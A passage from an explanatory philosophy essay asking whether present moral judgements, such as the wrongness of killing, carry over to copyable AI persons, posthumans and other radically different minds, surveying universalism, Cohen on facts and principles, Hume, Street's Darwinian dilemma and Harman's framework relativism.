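# Whether present value judgements apply to radically different future minds and worlds

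## What it means for a value judgement to carry over

People often call one imagined far future a utopia and another a horror, using standards that developed among present humans, who live seven or eight decades, die once and cannot copy themselves. Whether such judgements hold for minds and worlds very unlike ours is a question for both ethics and metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. A *value judgement* is a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong, just or worth wanting. It *carries over* to another kind of mind or world if it is still true there, or still has authority there, meaning that it gives somebody a reason to act.

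### The backup case

Suppose a future society whose members are conscious persons running on computers. They can copy themselves, or pause for a year and start again. Each keeps a backup, and if an accident destroys her, a clinic installs the backup in a new body. One member deliberately destroys another. A week later the victim wakes from her backup, healthy but missing five months of memories. People today judge that killing is wrong. Does that judgement apply to what happened?

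In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel works through a smaller version of the problem. Shriya, an AI person, pays for a backup once a year. She dies, and a week later Shriya-2 turns up, installed from a backup five months old. To Shriya-2, it seems that she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She keeps Shriya's possessions, but she has to retake a knitting course and doesn't remember Shriya's July promise to lecture in China. Schwitzgebel then considers older backups. One made ten years earlier would bring Shriya back at twenty-five instead of thirty-five, and one made when she was five would bring back a child who would probably grow into somebody else. He leaves open whether killing Shriya-2 would be murder and whether it matters if her backup is ten days or ten years old, but he thinks "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree.

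Minds that can be copied or paused also make it harder to apply present value judgements. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel has Shriya install the backup while she is still alive, so that two Shriyas exist at once and begin to diverge, one at the laboratory and the other at home with a baby. He also imagines minds that run at a hundredth of human speed, or stop and restart at will. *Strange Intelligence* argues that AI persons might deserve the same rights as humans and yet live in ways that break the background assumptions of ordinary moral thinking. Anders Sandberg, who studies whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software), similarly told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that stopping, deleting and restoring emulations "confuses many ethical systems".

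### Changes in circumstances, in minds and in values

A future can differ from the present in its circumstances, its minds, or the values its people hold. Circumstances include how scarce things are, whether and how people die, and how many people there are. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a wealthy AI person makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for an election. Every duplicate may think and feel much as a human does, but "one person, one vote" now has an effect its supporters never had in mind.

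Minds differ when their capacities, experiences or motives differ. Robin Hanson, whom Schwitzgebel cites, imagines people who make a thousand copies of themselves to think over a hard decision, such as whether to marry someone, then follow the majority and let the copies cease to exist. A copy who was completely indifferent to ceasing to exist would have different motives from most present humans, whatever her circumstances.

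The values people hold have often changed. Danaher recalls in *Axiological Futurism* that for a very long time most societies considered slaves and women morally inferior to property-owning men. This view lost its hold over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries without anyone altering the human brain.

In practice these changes cause one another, which is one reason people confuse them. Danaher says that some value change may follow from changes in society. He also points out that people's values can change even if moral truth never does, because people may move closer to the truth or further from it. Sometimes people keep an abstract value but revise what falls under it. For example, they may still care about justice but come to think that it requires progressive taxation.

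It still helps to identify which change in an example prompts the reader's judgement. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Shriya and Alaleh have a humanlike range of emotions and, as far as feasible, humanlike cognition. The basic backup case therefore changes what death involves but leaves the minds almost unchanged. A reader who feels that killing would matter less in that society has not yet had to consider an alien psychology, let alone an alien morality.

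### Truth, knowledge and guidance

Someone who says that present values "don't apply" to the backup society could mean that the judgement against killing is not true there. She could also mean that nobody alive today can tell whether it is true there. Or she could mean that, true or not, it should not influence what people do now. These claims need separate arguments, and philosophers accept one while rejecting another.

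In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) incline towards the view that there are moral facts, and they count the rights movements of the twentieth century as progress towards appreciating them. But they doubt how well we can know what those facts imply for radically different minds. They compare everyday moral intuition with everyday physical intuition, which works well for throwing stones and badly for anything very small or very fast. Physicists can correct their intuitions with good theories. Moral philosophers also have theories, such as "maximise happiness", but they choose among them partly by checking them against intuition. For example, maximising happiness would mean giving every cookie to a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more pleasure from each cookie than anyone else does. Most people reject the theory because this result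 seems wrong to them. If intuition is unreliable about such creatures, the check fails in the cases where the theory most needs checking.

This argument gives a reason to expect mistakes about some unfamiliar minds, but not about all of them. Schwitzgebel and Garza make an exception, since they are confident that it would be a moral disaster to build large numbers of AIs as self-aware and as capable of suffering as humans, only to torture and enslave them for trivial reasons. The exception is presumably safe because such minds would resemble ours in the respects that matter. It is harder to say what follows for minds that resemble ours in only some of those respects.

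Danaher considers the broader doubt that everyone is inside a moral paradigm and cannot imagine life outside it. He replies that historians and anthropologists regularly reconstruct outlooks they do not share. A modern historian of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it. This reply seems right about description, since people can probably learn what a strange society values, or at least make a decent attempt. But they may not be able to tell whether those values are correct, and Danaher grants that the doubt has more force there.

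Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, combines the answers the other way round, suggesting that present values can guide a choice without being true in the strong sense. He doubts that it is even coherent for a value to have authority over everyone, regardless of what they want. If he is right, the judgement against killing has no such authority over the backup society or over us. Yet he finds it plausible that people deciding now about radical enhancement, meaning technology that would lift human abilities far beyond present limits, can choose only by the desires and values they already have.

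A person could also be certain that the killing in the backup society is wrong and still give it no weight today, because nothing she does will affect it or because she thinks its members should settle the matter themselves. People may also have to make decisions about a future they cannot evaluate. Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concludes that assessing the desirability of a posthuman future is "close to impossible", but a government that agrees with him must still decide whether to fund the research.

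### Realism, anti-realism and relativism

Ordinary ethics asks whether killing is wrong. Metaethics asks what kind of claim "killing is wrong" is, what could make it true, and how anyone could find out. *Realism* is the view that there are moral facts, which people can get right or wrong and which believing does not create. *Anti-realism* is the view that there are no such facts, so that moral judgements either express attitudes or try to describe something that isn't there. *Relativism* is the view that moral judgements can be true or false, but only relative to something, such as a culture or a set of standards. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford quotes, defines the cultural version as the claim that "the truth or falsehood of moral judgments is relative to a culture". (Agar rejects that claim.)

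These views are not sharply distinct. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that an action's being right might just consist in ordinary humans tending to regard it as right if they considered it carefully enough. They compare this to a theory of colour on which a thing is brown if it looks brown to ordinary viewers in normal conditions. Moral facts would then exist, and a careless person could be mistaken about them, but they would depend on what humans are like. This limits how wrong careful humans could be about the backup society. An obvious question is why human reactions should settle the matter once other beings can consider it just as carefully.

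A view is not relativist just because it says that the right act depends on the circumstances, though people often call such views relativist. A doctor who gives penicillin to one patient but withholds it from another who is allergic follows the same rule in both cases, which is to do what will help the patient. Any realist can accept this, and so can anyone who thinks that a single moral code binds the whole universe.

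Relativism makes the stronger claim that "this is wrong" can be true by one set of standards and false by another, even when everything about the act, the people involved and the consequences is the same, and that there is no further fact about which set is correct. A judgement whose truth changes only when the facts of the case change does not involve relativism. Someone who says that killing matters less where people have backups could be a relativist, but she could equally mean that backups change the consequences of killing.

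### How different is "radically different"?

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a rough measure. He calls a condition *posthuman* if it has at least one of the following features:

- more than a trillion people
- a life expectancy of over 500 years
- a large share of the population more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum in cognitive capacity
- near-total control of their own sensory input, for most people and most of the time
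- psychological suffering so reduced that it seldom occurs
- some other change as large or as profound as any of these.

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary, but the backup society easily qualifies as posthuman. In uploading, engineers scan a human brain and run the result as software. Bostrom says this would almost certainly produce a posthuman condition because of its effects on population, sensory control and life expectancy. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so the population could grow explosively. He also mentions periodic backups as extra security for the uploads.

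The list is an incomplete measure of difference in general. It describes a civilisation's condition and doesn't require any change to human nature, so a trillion people exactly like present people would count as posthuman. It also doesn't mention values, so a society of ordinary humans with a thoroughly unfamiliar morality might meet none of the five specific criteria, even though it could be harder to judge than the trillion people. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) instead considers the capacities of individual beings, grouped under healthspan, cognition and emotion. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether their values could apply to a posthuman, a being that is descended from humans or made by them and has capacities or a way of life far outside the human range. The word "posthuman" is also neutral. Bostrom warns that "up" in his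 charts of technological development does not have to mean "better".

### How the question arose

According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made it easier to see present humanity as an early phase of evolution rather than its endpoint. H. G. Wells used the idea in his novel *The Time Machine* (1895), where humanity's descendants have split into two species. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal seriously predicted such a split. He expected people to extend their tools into living matter, and thought that one part of humanity might perfect the existing form while the other went "groping unsteadily beyond it" (quoted in Blackford). English-speaking philosophers mostly ignored the subject until the 1980s. Jonathan Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984) argued that our descendants might thank us for raising human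 intelligence past its natural limit, an argument that already appeals to what later people would think of the decision. From the 1990s the debate over human enhancement set transhumanists, who want to overcome human biological limits, against "bioconservatives" such as Francis Fukuyama, Michael Sandel and Leon Kass. Blackford points out a difficulty for both sides, which is that radically enhanced people would assess the results by values that their own enhanced lives had shaped.

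### Five positions

Universalists hold that the basic principles of morality apply to every mind in every world, even if what those principles require varies with the facts. Framework relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to a set of moral standards, just as a seated passenger is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the track. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended a *relativism of distance*, on which there is no point in appraising ways of life that the appraisers could not realistically adopt. Agar and other defenders of kind-relative value hold that an experience or a way of living can be valuable for one kind of being but not for another. Sceptics about comparison, such as Holm, doubt that present humans can evaluate radically different lives at all.

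## The view that basic moral principles hold for every mind and world

A universalist can agree that the backup society ought to run on very different rules from ours, but she thinks the same basic moral principles apply to both. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, who rejected universalism, described it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) as a belief in "eternal fitnesses and unfitnesses of things", which are the same for every rational being and bind God as well as humans.

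### Kant, Sidgwick and necessary truths

Immanuel Kant gave the view its best-known defence in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He thought that moral requirements apply to people whether or not they feel like complying. If lying were wrong only because humans happen to dislike deception, somebody who lacked that dislike would have no reason to be honest. Kant concluded that morality's authority can't come from anything peculiar to human nature. He traced it to the capacity to act on reasons, which anybody subject to a moral requirement must have. The law against lying therefore binds all rational beings, human or not, although people still need to know what humans are like to apply it to human life. Kant also thought that a perfectly good being would never experience the law as a command, because it would never want to break it. The same might be true of a posthuman with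 no selfish impulses, though lying would still be wrong for her.

Henry Sidgwick reached a similar result in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by taking no particular person's standpoint, but "the point of view of the universe". From there, one individual's good matters no more than another's, whatever their species or century, unless there is more of it or it is easier to bring about. Sidgwick also held that it can't be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different individuals. Some difference in their natures or circumstances has to provide a reasonable ground. This allows a great deal of unequal treatment. For example, a being that cannot drown doesn't need protection from drowning. But whoever proposes unequal treatment has to name the difference and explain why it matters, and pointing out that someone is posthuman does not yet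 do that.

Many recent realists say that the basic moral truths are *necessary*, meaning that they could not have been otherwise, but that they apply differently in different circumstances. For example, it is wrong to shut a human in an empty room for a year, but perhaps harmless to do it to someone who has paused herself for that year and won't notice. A single principle against harming people without good reason could explain both verdicts.

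Necessity is plausible because two acts that are alike in every other respect surely can't differ in whether they are wrong. If killing matters less in the backup society, some feature of that society must explain why, and that feature should have the same effect wherever else it occurs. But a relativist can accept this within a single set of moral standards, so it doesn't show that one set applies to everyone.

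### Cohen on facts and principles

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to show that moral rules which depend on facts always rest on something that does not. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, lays out the argument of Cohen's article "Facts and Principles", published that year. It has three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
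2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which the person would still accept if she stopped believing the fact.
3. If the more basic principle also depends on a fact, she can repeat the question, but the answers soon come to rest on a principle that depends on no fact.

Ronzoni and Valentini (2008) work through Cohen's own example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Somebody believes that people should keep their promises because others can safely pursue their projects only if they do. That fact is a reason to keep a promise only if people's projects matter, so she must also believe that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She can believe this whether or not keeping promises helps. Perhaps she believes it because people can be happy only if they pursue their own projects. Then she also needs the principle that we should promote people's happiness, and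 that principle may not rest on any fact.

Cohen gives two reasons why this can't go on forever. It would require infinitely many principles, and few people will think there are that many. Also, someone who could never finish the sequence wouldn't know why she holds her principles.

A *fundamental principle* is one at the end of such a chain. A *derivative principle* follows from a more basic one together with facts. If Cohen is right, derivative principles may stop applying in a strange enough future, but fundamental principles apply whatever the facts are. In a world whose inhabitants had no projects, for example, this person's reason for keeping promises would no longer apply, but the principle about happiness still would.

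Cohen's argument doesn't establish universalism. His thesis is that if facts support any principles, some principles rest on no facts. He believed that there are true principles, but he didn't claim to have shown it here, and he meant the thesis to be neutral between realists and their opponents. The argument also doesn't show that everyone's chain of justification ends in the same principle. One society's might end with "promote happiness" and another's with "uphold the honour of the ancestors", and neither principle would rest on a fact. A universalist would have to add a claim like Kant's or Sidgwick's to reach a morality for every mind.

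### Objections to Cohen

Several critics suspect that the chain either never stops or stops somewhere uninteresting. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise grants Achilles the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows, then another premise about that one, without end. The economist Brad DeLong, commenting on Bertram's post, asked whether Cohen's argument was any different. Cohen had already answered this in a passage of his article that Bertram quotes. He is asking why a fact is a reason for a principle, not demanding an extra premise to make an inference valid, and his question no longer arises once a principle rests on no fact. Ypi (2012) raises a related regress, modelled on an ancient objection to Plato. Plato explained what all men have in common by the Form of Man, and his critics asked what the Form and the men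 have in common. Ypi thinks that Cohen's stopping point faces a similar challenge. Perhaps it does, but even an endless chain of principles wouldn't show that a fact could support a principle without the help of another principle.

 

Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that the thesis is trivial, which is a more damaging complaint. Whenever a fact supports a rule, anyone can write "if this fact holds, follow this rule" and call the result independent of facts. "If death is permanent, don't kill" is still true in the backup society, but it is no help there. Bertram expects fundamental principles to have more content, and suggests something like "all beings with characteristics X have the right to equal concern and respect". That would be useful in the backup society if someone can specify X.

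Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes two ways a principle can involve facts. It may mention them, as "feed the hungry" mentions hunger, or it may apply only where certain facts hold. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles that mention facts. So a principle can be fundamental in Cohen's sense and still be about hunger, pain or promises, which some minds may not have.

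Cohen's main target was *constructivism*, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. In John Rawls's version, imaginary parties choose principles of justice for their society, and they need general facts about people and institutions to choose at all. Cohen replied that the procedure relies on a deeper idea, that persons are free and equal, so the principles it selects are not fundamental. Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain of justification ends in a principle that doesn't rest on facts, but they think it can be a principle about how to theorise, which rules out starting from assumptions that go beyond what anyone can plausibly claim to know. They imagine three people who must live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and the third wants equality. None can prove the others wrong, so they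 must reason from premises they all accept.

This may not avoid a substantive moral commitment. Ronzoni and Valentini say that imposing one's view by force would be contrary to reason, but someone who doesn't care about justifying herself to others may not see why. Their example also depends on people needing to coordinate, and a sufficiently powerful posthuman might not need to.

A modest but useful part of Cohen's argument survives. Anyone who says that a moral rule no longer holds in another world because the facts are different there needs to explain why those facts mattered, and her explanation will usually contain a principle that she can still apply.

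### Why killing is wrong where people have backups

Suppose killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future. The principle is that one should not take such a future from anybody, and the relevant fact is that death takes all of it. In the backup society, the victim keeps most of her future. She loses a week, during which she doesn't exist. She did live the five missing months, but she loses the skills, friendships and plans that came out of them, and whatever these would have added to her later life. The principle therefore still counts against killing her, but the wrong is closer to serious injury than to murder. Killing her is worse if the backup is older, and a backup from her early childhood would save almost nothing that the adult hoped for.

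The risk that the backup will fail also matters. Say that she could expect another 500 years of life and that one installation in a hundred fails. Her expected loss from being killed is then five years (0.01 × 500), far more than the missing months. A society of very long-lived people would therefore have good reason to punish killing severely, even if nearly every victim came back.

All this assumes that the person who wakes up in the clinic is the victim. If she is somebody new with the victim's memories, the victim has lost her whole future and the backup hasn't made the killing any less bad. People who agree on the moral principle could therefore disagree about the case because they disagree about personal identity.

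If killing is wrong instead because it violates the victim's consent, the backup matters much less, since she did not agree to let anyone destroy her body. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's constructivism, as Ronzoni and Valentini describe it, supports a similar result. She asks which principles a group of minimally rational agents who have to deal with one another could all adopt. That excludes coercion, because its victims cannot act on the principle their oppressors act on. The test doesn't refer to human bodies or permanent death, so it could apply to persons running on computers.

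Consent doesn't explain very well how bad the killing is, since borrowing a hat without permission also violates consent. To explain why destroying a body is worse, we seem to need to mention what the owner loses or how much control over her life someone has taken from her, and a backup may affect either.

At present one rule against killing covers two concerns, that the victim loses everything and that she has not agreed to it, because almost every killing involves both. If people could be restored from backups, killing would not always be an irreparable loss, but the principle that nobody may kill a person against her will would still apply. The copies in Robin Hanson's example raise the opposite problem. They agree to cease to exist after voting on their original's marriage, so they have no complaint about consent, but each may still lose a future if nobody restores her.

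None of this requires a new morality for the backup society, but it does expose a difficulty. A commenter on Bertram's post observes that people's most secure moral beliefs need not be their most abstract ones. Most people are surer that killing is wrong than they are of any particular theory of why. In ordinary cases they can judge a killing without settling on a theory, but in the backup society the verdict depends on which theory is correct.

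### Hume on abundance and on the weak

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that a central part of morality would disappear if circumstances changed enough. By "justice" he mostly means the rules of property and promises. If nature gave everybody everything they could want without any work, he argues, nobody would bother to divide goods up, just as nobody divides up air, because anyone whose things were taken could easily get others just as good. Extreme scarcity has the same effect. After a shipwreck, he says, it is no crime to seize whatever will keep one alive, whoever owns it. Justice is useful only in the ordinary human condition between these extremes, where goods are limited and people are partial to themselves and their friends.

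A universalist can accept nearly all of this. Property rules derive from a more basic principle, which Hume himself supplies, that rules should serve the good of society. He never suggests that the good of society stops mattering when food is plentiful. Hume would add that people care about usefulness only because they have certain feelings, so even this principle rests on a fact about human nature. But this only explains why people approve of useful rules. If someone offers it as a justification, Cohen can ask why those feelings should have any authority.

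It's also doubtful that a rich future would have the kind of abundance Hume's argument needs, in which everything has an equally good replacement. When Schwitzgebel's two Shriyas coexist, one of them is at home with the baby, and manufacturing can't produce a second baby who is the same child. Votes would also be no easier to share fairly if a rich man could make a million voters. Hume also imagines people so benevolent that each is "a second self to another", which would make promises pointless. Copies come closer to this than any human family at first, but they then begin to diverge and might need promises again.

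Hume's other case is harder to reconcile with universalism. He imagines rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He says humans should treat them gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could have no rights or property, and would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it. Hume thinks this is plainly the human relation to animals. He also remarks that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to throw off even the restraints of humanity.

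When goods are abundant, nobody loses anything by the absence of property, but a weak creature can lose its home, understand what has happened and object. Hume says that justice towards such creatures would be useless because exercising such secure power over them never causes any inconvenience, but it causes the creatures a great deal. He reaches his conclusion only by leaving them out of the society whose good counts, and their weakness is no reason to do that. By Sidgwick's test, a difference in strength may justify giving someone a lighter load to carry, but it's hard to see how it could justify taking her house.

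If posthumans could ignore any human resistance, then on Hume's account they would owe humans gentle treatment and nothing more. They could take over a city for its land and move its inhabitants somewhere comfortable without committing an injustice. Hume applies this only to creatures "incapable of all resistance", so humans who could still put up some resistance would keep their claim to justice. On this view, people could lose their rights as their bargaining position got worse, and the posthumans, if they started out weak, would have had no rights against the humans who made them.

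Even the gentle treatment isn't secure, because on Hume's account only compassion restrains the strong, and posthumans might have none. A universalist can say that posthumans who mistreated the weak would still be acting wrongly. That might move a posthuman who cares about acting rightly, but it wouldn't protect anyone from one who doesn't. Kant's claim that rational beings have reason to obey the moral law doesn't imply that they will.

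People who find Hume's conclusion intolerable when humans are the victims can't consistently accept it when humans are the stronger party. If it would be unjust for posthumans to seize a human city, that is presumably because of what its inhabitants can lose and understand, and humans would then owe justice to weaker rational creatures for the same reason.

### Bees, lions and the origins of moral judgement

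So far the universalist has relied on moral judgements that evolved creatures make. In *The Descent of Man* (2nd edition, 1874), Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's, but he didn't think it would be the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

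Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution of the popular question". Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of the community. A universalist can use that answer to argue that bees and humans share a concern for the common good but differ in what it takes to achieve it. But the universalist also has to explain why intelligent bees should care about their individual brothers, and Sidgwick's confidence doesn't show that they would.

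In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses this kind of case to build a general argument against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and judgements about reasons. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on them. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to care for their children ahead of strangers and to return favours. A creature with the opposite attitudes would run off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants.

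Street argues that selection shaped simple tendencies rather than moral judgements themselves. These tendencies, like the pull that a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, then influenced what people judge on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and the mothers wouldn't resent them for long. If humans had evolved more like social insects, each might value her own survival only for its use to the community. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on the outline being right.

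A realist then has to explain how selection is related to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection doesn't help, because people can test an evaluative judgement only against other evaluative judgements, and selection has influenced those too.

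Another possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with a simpler one, the *adaptive link account*. On the simpler account, creatures who felt that they should feed their young fed them, and so left more young. This explanation works whether or not they were right. Noticing a fire clearly helps an animal survive, but it is much harder to see how noticing a moral truth would help, beyond the behaviour it leads to. The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A tracking account cannot plausibly say that people developed this tendency because outsiders really do deserve less.

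Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In the version she sketches, what people have reason to do depends on which of their judgements would survive being tested against all the others. People can still make serious mistakes. But intelligent bees would start from different attitudes and could end up with different truths about what they have reason to do, and neither bees nor humans would be overlooking anything.

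### Realist replies

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account by arguing that three main objections to it are flawed, and concludes that realists can resist Street's dilemma. *Darwin and moral realism* takes a normative claim and argues that realists can defend one answer to Street if the claim is true and the other if it is false, so the reply doesn't depend on choosing one side of the dilemma. It concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had. This may well be right, but those worries are serious when the question is what a bee-like or posthuman mind ought to do.

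Another common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard class, says that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and that it seems crazy to claim that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street doesn't take this as a refutation. She thinks the dilemma probably does extend to reasons for belief, although she doesn't argue for that there.

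Realists can also give up some moral judgements to keep others. Natural selection explains very well why people favour their own children. It is less obvious why selection would produce Sidgwick's principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended the principle on these grounds. If they are right, impartial moral beliefs are the most likely to hold for other minds, and many cherished beliefs about family are not impartial. Street would ask what supports the impartial principle, if not other judgements that selection has shaped.

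Pain seems the most likely thing to be bad in every world. Street imagines a patient whose medicine makes him enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. She says it's implausible that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. So if pain is just a kind of sensation, it isn't bad for everyone. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feels it as something to get rid of, pain may be bad wherever it occurs, but its badness depends partly on that creature's attitude. Street takes this as a defeat for realism. A universalist need not worry much about it, because "it is bad for a creature to feel something that it experiences as unbearable" could hold for humans, bees and posthumans, even if very different sensations torment them.

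Universalism doesn't strictly need realism. O'Neill's test doesn't rely on independent moral facts, and it is supposed to work for any group of minimally rational agents who depend on one another. If acting on reasons at all commits an agent to some moral principle, then Street's intelligent insects are committed to it too, wherever their instincts came from. Kant's followers have to answer whether acting on reasons does carry such a commitment, and the insects are a good test of their answer.

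### Minds to which the concepts may not apply

A principle can be true in every world yet apply to nothing in some of them. For example, "Never forge a signature" gives no guidance in a world without writing. Universalists rely on principles that involve concepts such as *person*, *consent* and *welfare*, which people developed for beings with one body, one continuous stream of memory and fairly stable desires.

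The principle "don't kill people without their consent" is hard to apply when it is unclear whose consent is needed. Suppose a woman agrees on Monday that any copy of her may be deleted on Friday. On Tuesday she makes a thousand copies, who all remember agreeing, and on Thursday four hundred of them change their minds. They may be four hundred people about to be killed against their will, or parts of one person having second thoughts about a decision. Until it is clear which, the principle doesn't settle whether deleting them is wrong. With a colony whose members have almost no concern for their own survival, it may be unclear whether to ask the members or the colony. Hume described a simpler case, a completely solitary and self-sufficient being, which he thought would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

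Universalists can respond by looking for more general concepts. They might replace "person" with "anything that can act on reasons", and "welfare" with "whatever can go better or worse from some point of view". The principles then apply to more minds but are less specific. "Don't make things go worse for anything that has a point of view" covers the copies and the colony, but it doesn't specify how many points of view there are or what would make things worse for each.

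Universalists can also accept that some of their principles don't apply to some minds. This doesn't make them relativists, because a principle about consent can still be true even if some beings can neither give nor refuse consent. Another principle, perhaps one about suffering, may still apply to those beings. But if a mind has nothing that corresponds to consent, welfare or reasons, the universalist's principles hold for it only in the sense that a rule about signatures holds for people who cannot write, where the rule is still valid but has nothing to apply to.

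## The view that moralities are like frames of reference

A framework relativist thinks nobody could pick the right basic moral principles, not just that the universalist has picked the wrong ones. On this view, an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework, just as an object moves only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train is moving relative to the track and at rest relative to the train, and there is no further fact about whether the passenger is *really* moving. Relativists rely heavily on this comparison with physics.

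### Motion and simultaneity

A frame of reference is a system of coordinates for recording where and when things happen. One frame might travel with the train while another stays fixed to the track. If the train is doing 30 metres per second and a child rolls a ball towards the front at 2, the ball's speed is 2 in the train's frame and 32 in the track's. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, in *Relativism about Morality*, credits Galileo with the discovery that there is only motion relative to a frame, and that no frame is more privileged than the others. (Strictly, this covers frames in steady motion. Everybody on a train can tell when it brakes, because the coffee spills.)

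Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that whether two events happen at the same time also depends on the frame. This is harder to accept, because simultaneity seems absolute. Boghossian retells Einstein's thought experiment, in which somebody in the middle of a moving boxcar sends flashes of light towards the front and back walls at the same moment. For her, the flashes reach the walls together. For an observer on the platform, the back wall is moving towards the light and the front wall is moving away from it, so the light reaches the back wall first. Strangely, both observers measure the same speed for the light, however fast the train is going.

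Suppose the boxcar is one light-second long by the passenger's measurements (about 300,000 kilometres, the distance light covers in a second) and passes the platform at 0.6 of the speed of light. For the passenger, each flash travels half a light-second and arrives after half a second, so they arrive simultaneously.

In Einstein's theory, a moving object is measured to be shorter along its direction of motion, here by a factor of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. For the platform observer, the boxcar is 0.8 light-seconds long, and each flash starts 0.4 light-seconds from its wall. The gap between the back wall and its flash closes at 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 light-seconds per second, so that flash arrives after 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.25 seconds. The gap at the front closes at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 light-seconds per second, so that flash arrives after 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 second. The two arrivals are simultaneous for the passenger but 0.75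 seconds apart for the platform observer.

In general, if two events are simultaneous in one frame and a distance L apart, an observer moving at speed v along the line between them will find that they are separated in time by

(vL/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. With these numbers that is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75 seconds again.

Neither observer has made a mistake, and both have allowed for the time light takes to reach their eyes. They agree about some things, such as the speed of light and a quantity called the invariant interval, but "Did the flashes happen at the same time?" has no answer until somebody specifies a frame.

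### Harman's thesis

Gilbert Harman, the best-known defender of framework relativism, thinks moralities are like frames of reference. "An act is never morally right or wrong, period," he writes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. He thinks an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, which he defines as a set of moral demands that the person in question has strong reasons to follow. The opposite view, absolutism, is that a single set of moral demands applies to everybody and everybody has strong reasons to follow it.

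Harman says that relativism is first of all a claim about how the world is, rather than about what moral sentences mean. "Stealing is wrong" may be short for "stealing is wrong by our standards", as "George is tall" is short for "George is tall for a man", but relativism doesn't depend on this. People who said five hundred years ago that the Earth stands still had never heard of frames of reference, so they didn't mean that it stands still relative to one. They meant that it stands still absolutely, and there turned out to be no facts about absolute rest. Similarly, somebody who says that slavery is wrong may well mean that it is absolutely wrong, and the relativist claims that there are no facts of that kind.

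Boghossian's *What is Relativism?* gives a good reason to state relativism as a claim about moral facts and not only about what our sentences mean. If it were only about meaning, there could still be absolute moral facts that our language had so far failed to describe, and a relativist wants to rule those out.

The obvious worry is that nearly everything anybody has said about right and wrong would then be false. Harman thinks this is too harsh. People who talk about motion are usually responding to motion relative to something, normally the ground, whether they realise it or not, so it makes sense to count "the cart is moving" as true if the cart is moving relative to the ground. Likewise, he would count an absolutist's "stealing is wrong" as true if stealing is wrong relative to the absolutist's own framework.

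In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) says that someone who discovers that her moral words presuppose something false has two options. She could give the words up, as people give up racist terms once they notice what the terms assume, or she could keep them and drop the assumption, as Einstein did with "simultaneous". He thinks the second option is clearly better.

James Dreier's *speaker-relativism*, set out in 1990, makes relativity part of the meaning of moral words. On his view, "wrong" behaves rather like "I". Everybody uses "I" by the same rule, but it refers to whoever is speaking. Similarly, "wrong" refers to different properties depending on the speaker's moral system. The standard objection to such views, which Harman takes from Charles Stevenson, is that they make real disagreements disappear. If one person says that abortion is wrong and another says that it isn't, they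 surely mean to contradict each other, unlike two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm not".

### Two arguments for relativism

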